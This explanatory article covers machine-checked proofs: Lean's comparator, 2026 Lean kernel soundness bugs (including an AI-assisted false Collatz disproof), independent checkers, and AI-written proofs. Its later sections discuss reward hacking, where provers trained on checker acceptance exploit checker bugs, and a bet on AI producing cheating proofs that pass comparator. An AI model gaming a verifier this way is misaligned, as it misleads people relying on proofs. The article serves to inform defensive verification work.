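A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began building one of the first proof-checking systems in the late 1960s.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Robert Pollack explained why anyone should believe a machine-checked proof by separating the proof's validity from the theorem's meaning. A program can check whether a file contains a valid proof in a given logic, so a sceptic who distrusts the original software can write a simple checker and run it on the file. Believing the result also requires reading the statement, because a checker can't determine whether the theorem means what people take it to mean.

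The argument is strongest when the checker is short. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simple logic, has about 400 lines. Rocq and Lean have richer logics and larger kernels, and both have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

Members of a project to verify Rocq's kernel reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in it. One bug made a fast evaluator confuse some of the alternatives in any data type with more than 256, so a user could prove that two alternatives were both equal and different.

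### Lean's comparator

A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a dishonest file can change what the notation in a theorem means, or insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for any proof that may be dishonest. It works as follows:

1. Someone who wants a proof writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem statement without a proof.
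2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates the submission's code from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and its definitions match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected checker accepts it.

Identical text in different Lean files can mean different things, as Eric Wieser pointed out in a discussion of such tools (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025). Comparing the text of two statements would therefore not be enough.

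After a successful check, users no longer have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. They still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox, the challenge file and everything it imports. They must also trust that no bug affects all the selected checkers. Logicians have proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added to it. Few mathematicians doubt that it does, so an error is more likely to come from the software.

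### Soundness bugs in 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the file contained no unfinished proofs but exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

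The bug involved data types defined in terms of other data types. To process one of these, the kernel builds a temporary type. If a parameter did not appear in any of the data fields, the temporary type omitted it, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file put an invalid expression in such a parameter and used it to derive a contradiction. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but the file sent its definition to the kernel directly.

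Listing the axioms did not help this time. The security company VulnCheck, which recorded the bug as a vulnerability in *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), notes that the false proof uses no axioms. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge that Comparator did not stop it either. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so the current version rejected the file. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel ready an hour after they received a bug report.

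Lean's release notes from July to September 2026 describe eight soundness bugs. The table shows the five for which the notes give details of how people found them.

| What went wrong | Found with | Would another check have stopped a false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepted a definition containing an undefined variable | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator |
| It did not check some parameters of data types | AI assistance | Yes, an up-to-date nanoda |
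| Whether it treated two expressions as equal depended on earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| It misjudged whether an expression was a logical statement | OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda, which had the same bug, but probably Lean4Lean |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

Patrick Hulin found the undefined-variable bug described in the notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had helped build Certigrad, reported the last three, which Lean's developers fixed in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). All five bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to have affected proofs written in good faith, but they matter to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or AI systems.

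### Independent and verified checkers

A false proof can pass several checkers only if each one has a bug. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five Lean checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers. By late November, the arena listed 36 entries, including variants of the same program and checkers written in COBOL and TeX. The fastest checked Lean's main mathematical library in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

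The Arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but many of the tests reproduce known bugs, which their developers have had the chance to fix. The results are therefore weak evidence about bugs that nobody has found yet.

Checkers that share code or ideas give much less protection than their number suggests. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, is a separate program whose developers have proved parts of it correct. This work led them to find and fix one soundness bug. But they had copied the official kernel's method for handling the data types in Kumar's file, so Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel. Their proofs did not yet cover that part.

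Lean's standard installation now also includes two fully verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. For Rocq, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a verified checker and a verified version of the main step in turning Rocq definitions into programs. Projects such as CompCert have had to trust that step. The work also showed that Rocq's official checker rejected some valid proofs.

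A verified checker is proved to follow the rules of its logic, but its users must still assume that those rules are consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Writing the proof used to be most of the work. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI systems translated a textbook's 1,276 statements, with proofs, from Rocq to Lean. People spent about two working days on the project, which would have taken an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. AI systems also solved several famous open problems in 2026, in some cases with a proof in Lean.

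Reading 13 million lines at one line per second would take 150 days without a break. If the checker works, people need to read only the theorem statement. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line and uses only school arithmetic. A theorem about a learner may depend on a project's own definitions of an MDP, a policy, the algorithm and convergence, which perhaps only a few people have read.

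Even experts can find it hard to tell what a short statement covers. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, proved a Lean version of a problem by Paul Erdős about writing numbers as sums of powers. The proof was correct, but the statement counted 1 as a power. A harder version that excludes 1 remained open at the time.

Benchmarks and projects increasingly divide the work this way. For Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, people write the problem statements, and comparator alone determines whether an AI system has solved them. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is building Palomar, a registry that publishes the exact statement of each verified result and the libraries it depends on. The Lean FRO also plans a single command that rechecks a project with every checker included in Lean.

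Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use AI provers to verify cryptographic code, and their guarantee depends on both Lean's kernel and the tools that translate the original Rust code into Lean. In May, two months before Kumar's file appeared, they took the optimistic view that the source of a proof is irrelevant because the kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

The argument for caution is that if developers train an AI prover by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its proof, exploiting a bug in the checker earns the same reward as proving the theorem. Lean's developers have changed their advice accordingly. The current Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and a revision added "unaligned AI" to the situations that call for the strictest checks.

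Two formal methods specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on how serious the danger is. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Max predicts that within a year an AI system will produce a flawed Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. He argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and that the models are improving quickly.

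Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice them sooner because exploits are fragile and Lean lets people examine a proof in many ways. For example, if somebody writes the invalid definition from Kumar's file as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error. Thomas concedes that his analysis barely covers misstated theorems.

So far, the evidence supports Thomas, since everyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could tell that it was a cheat. But people are immediately suspicious of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A theorem that a new learning algorithm converges sounds plausible and interests fewer people, so a false proof of it could go unnoticed for much longer.
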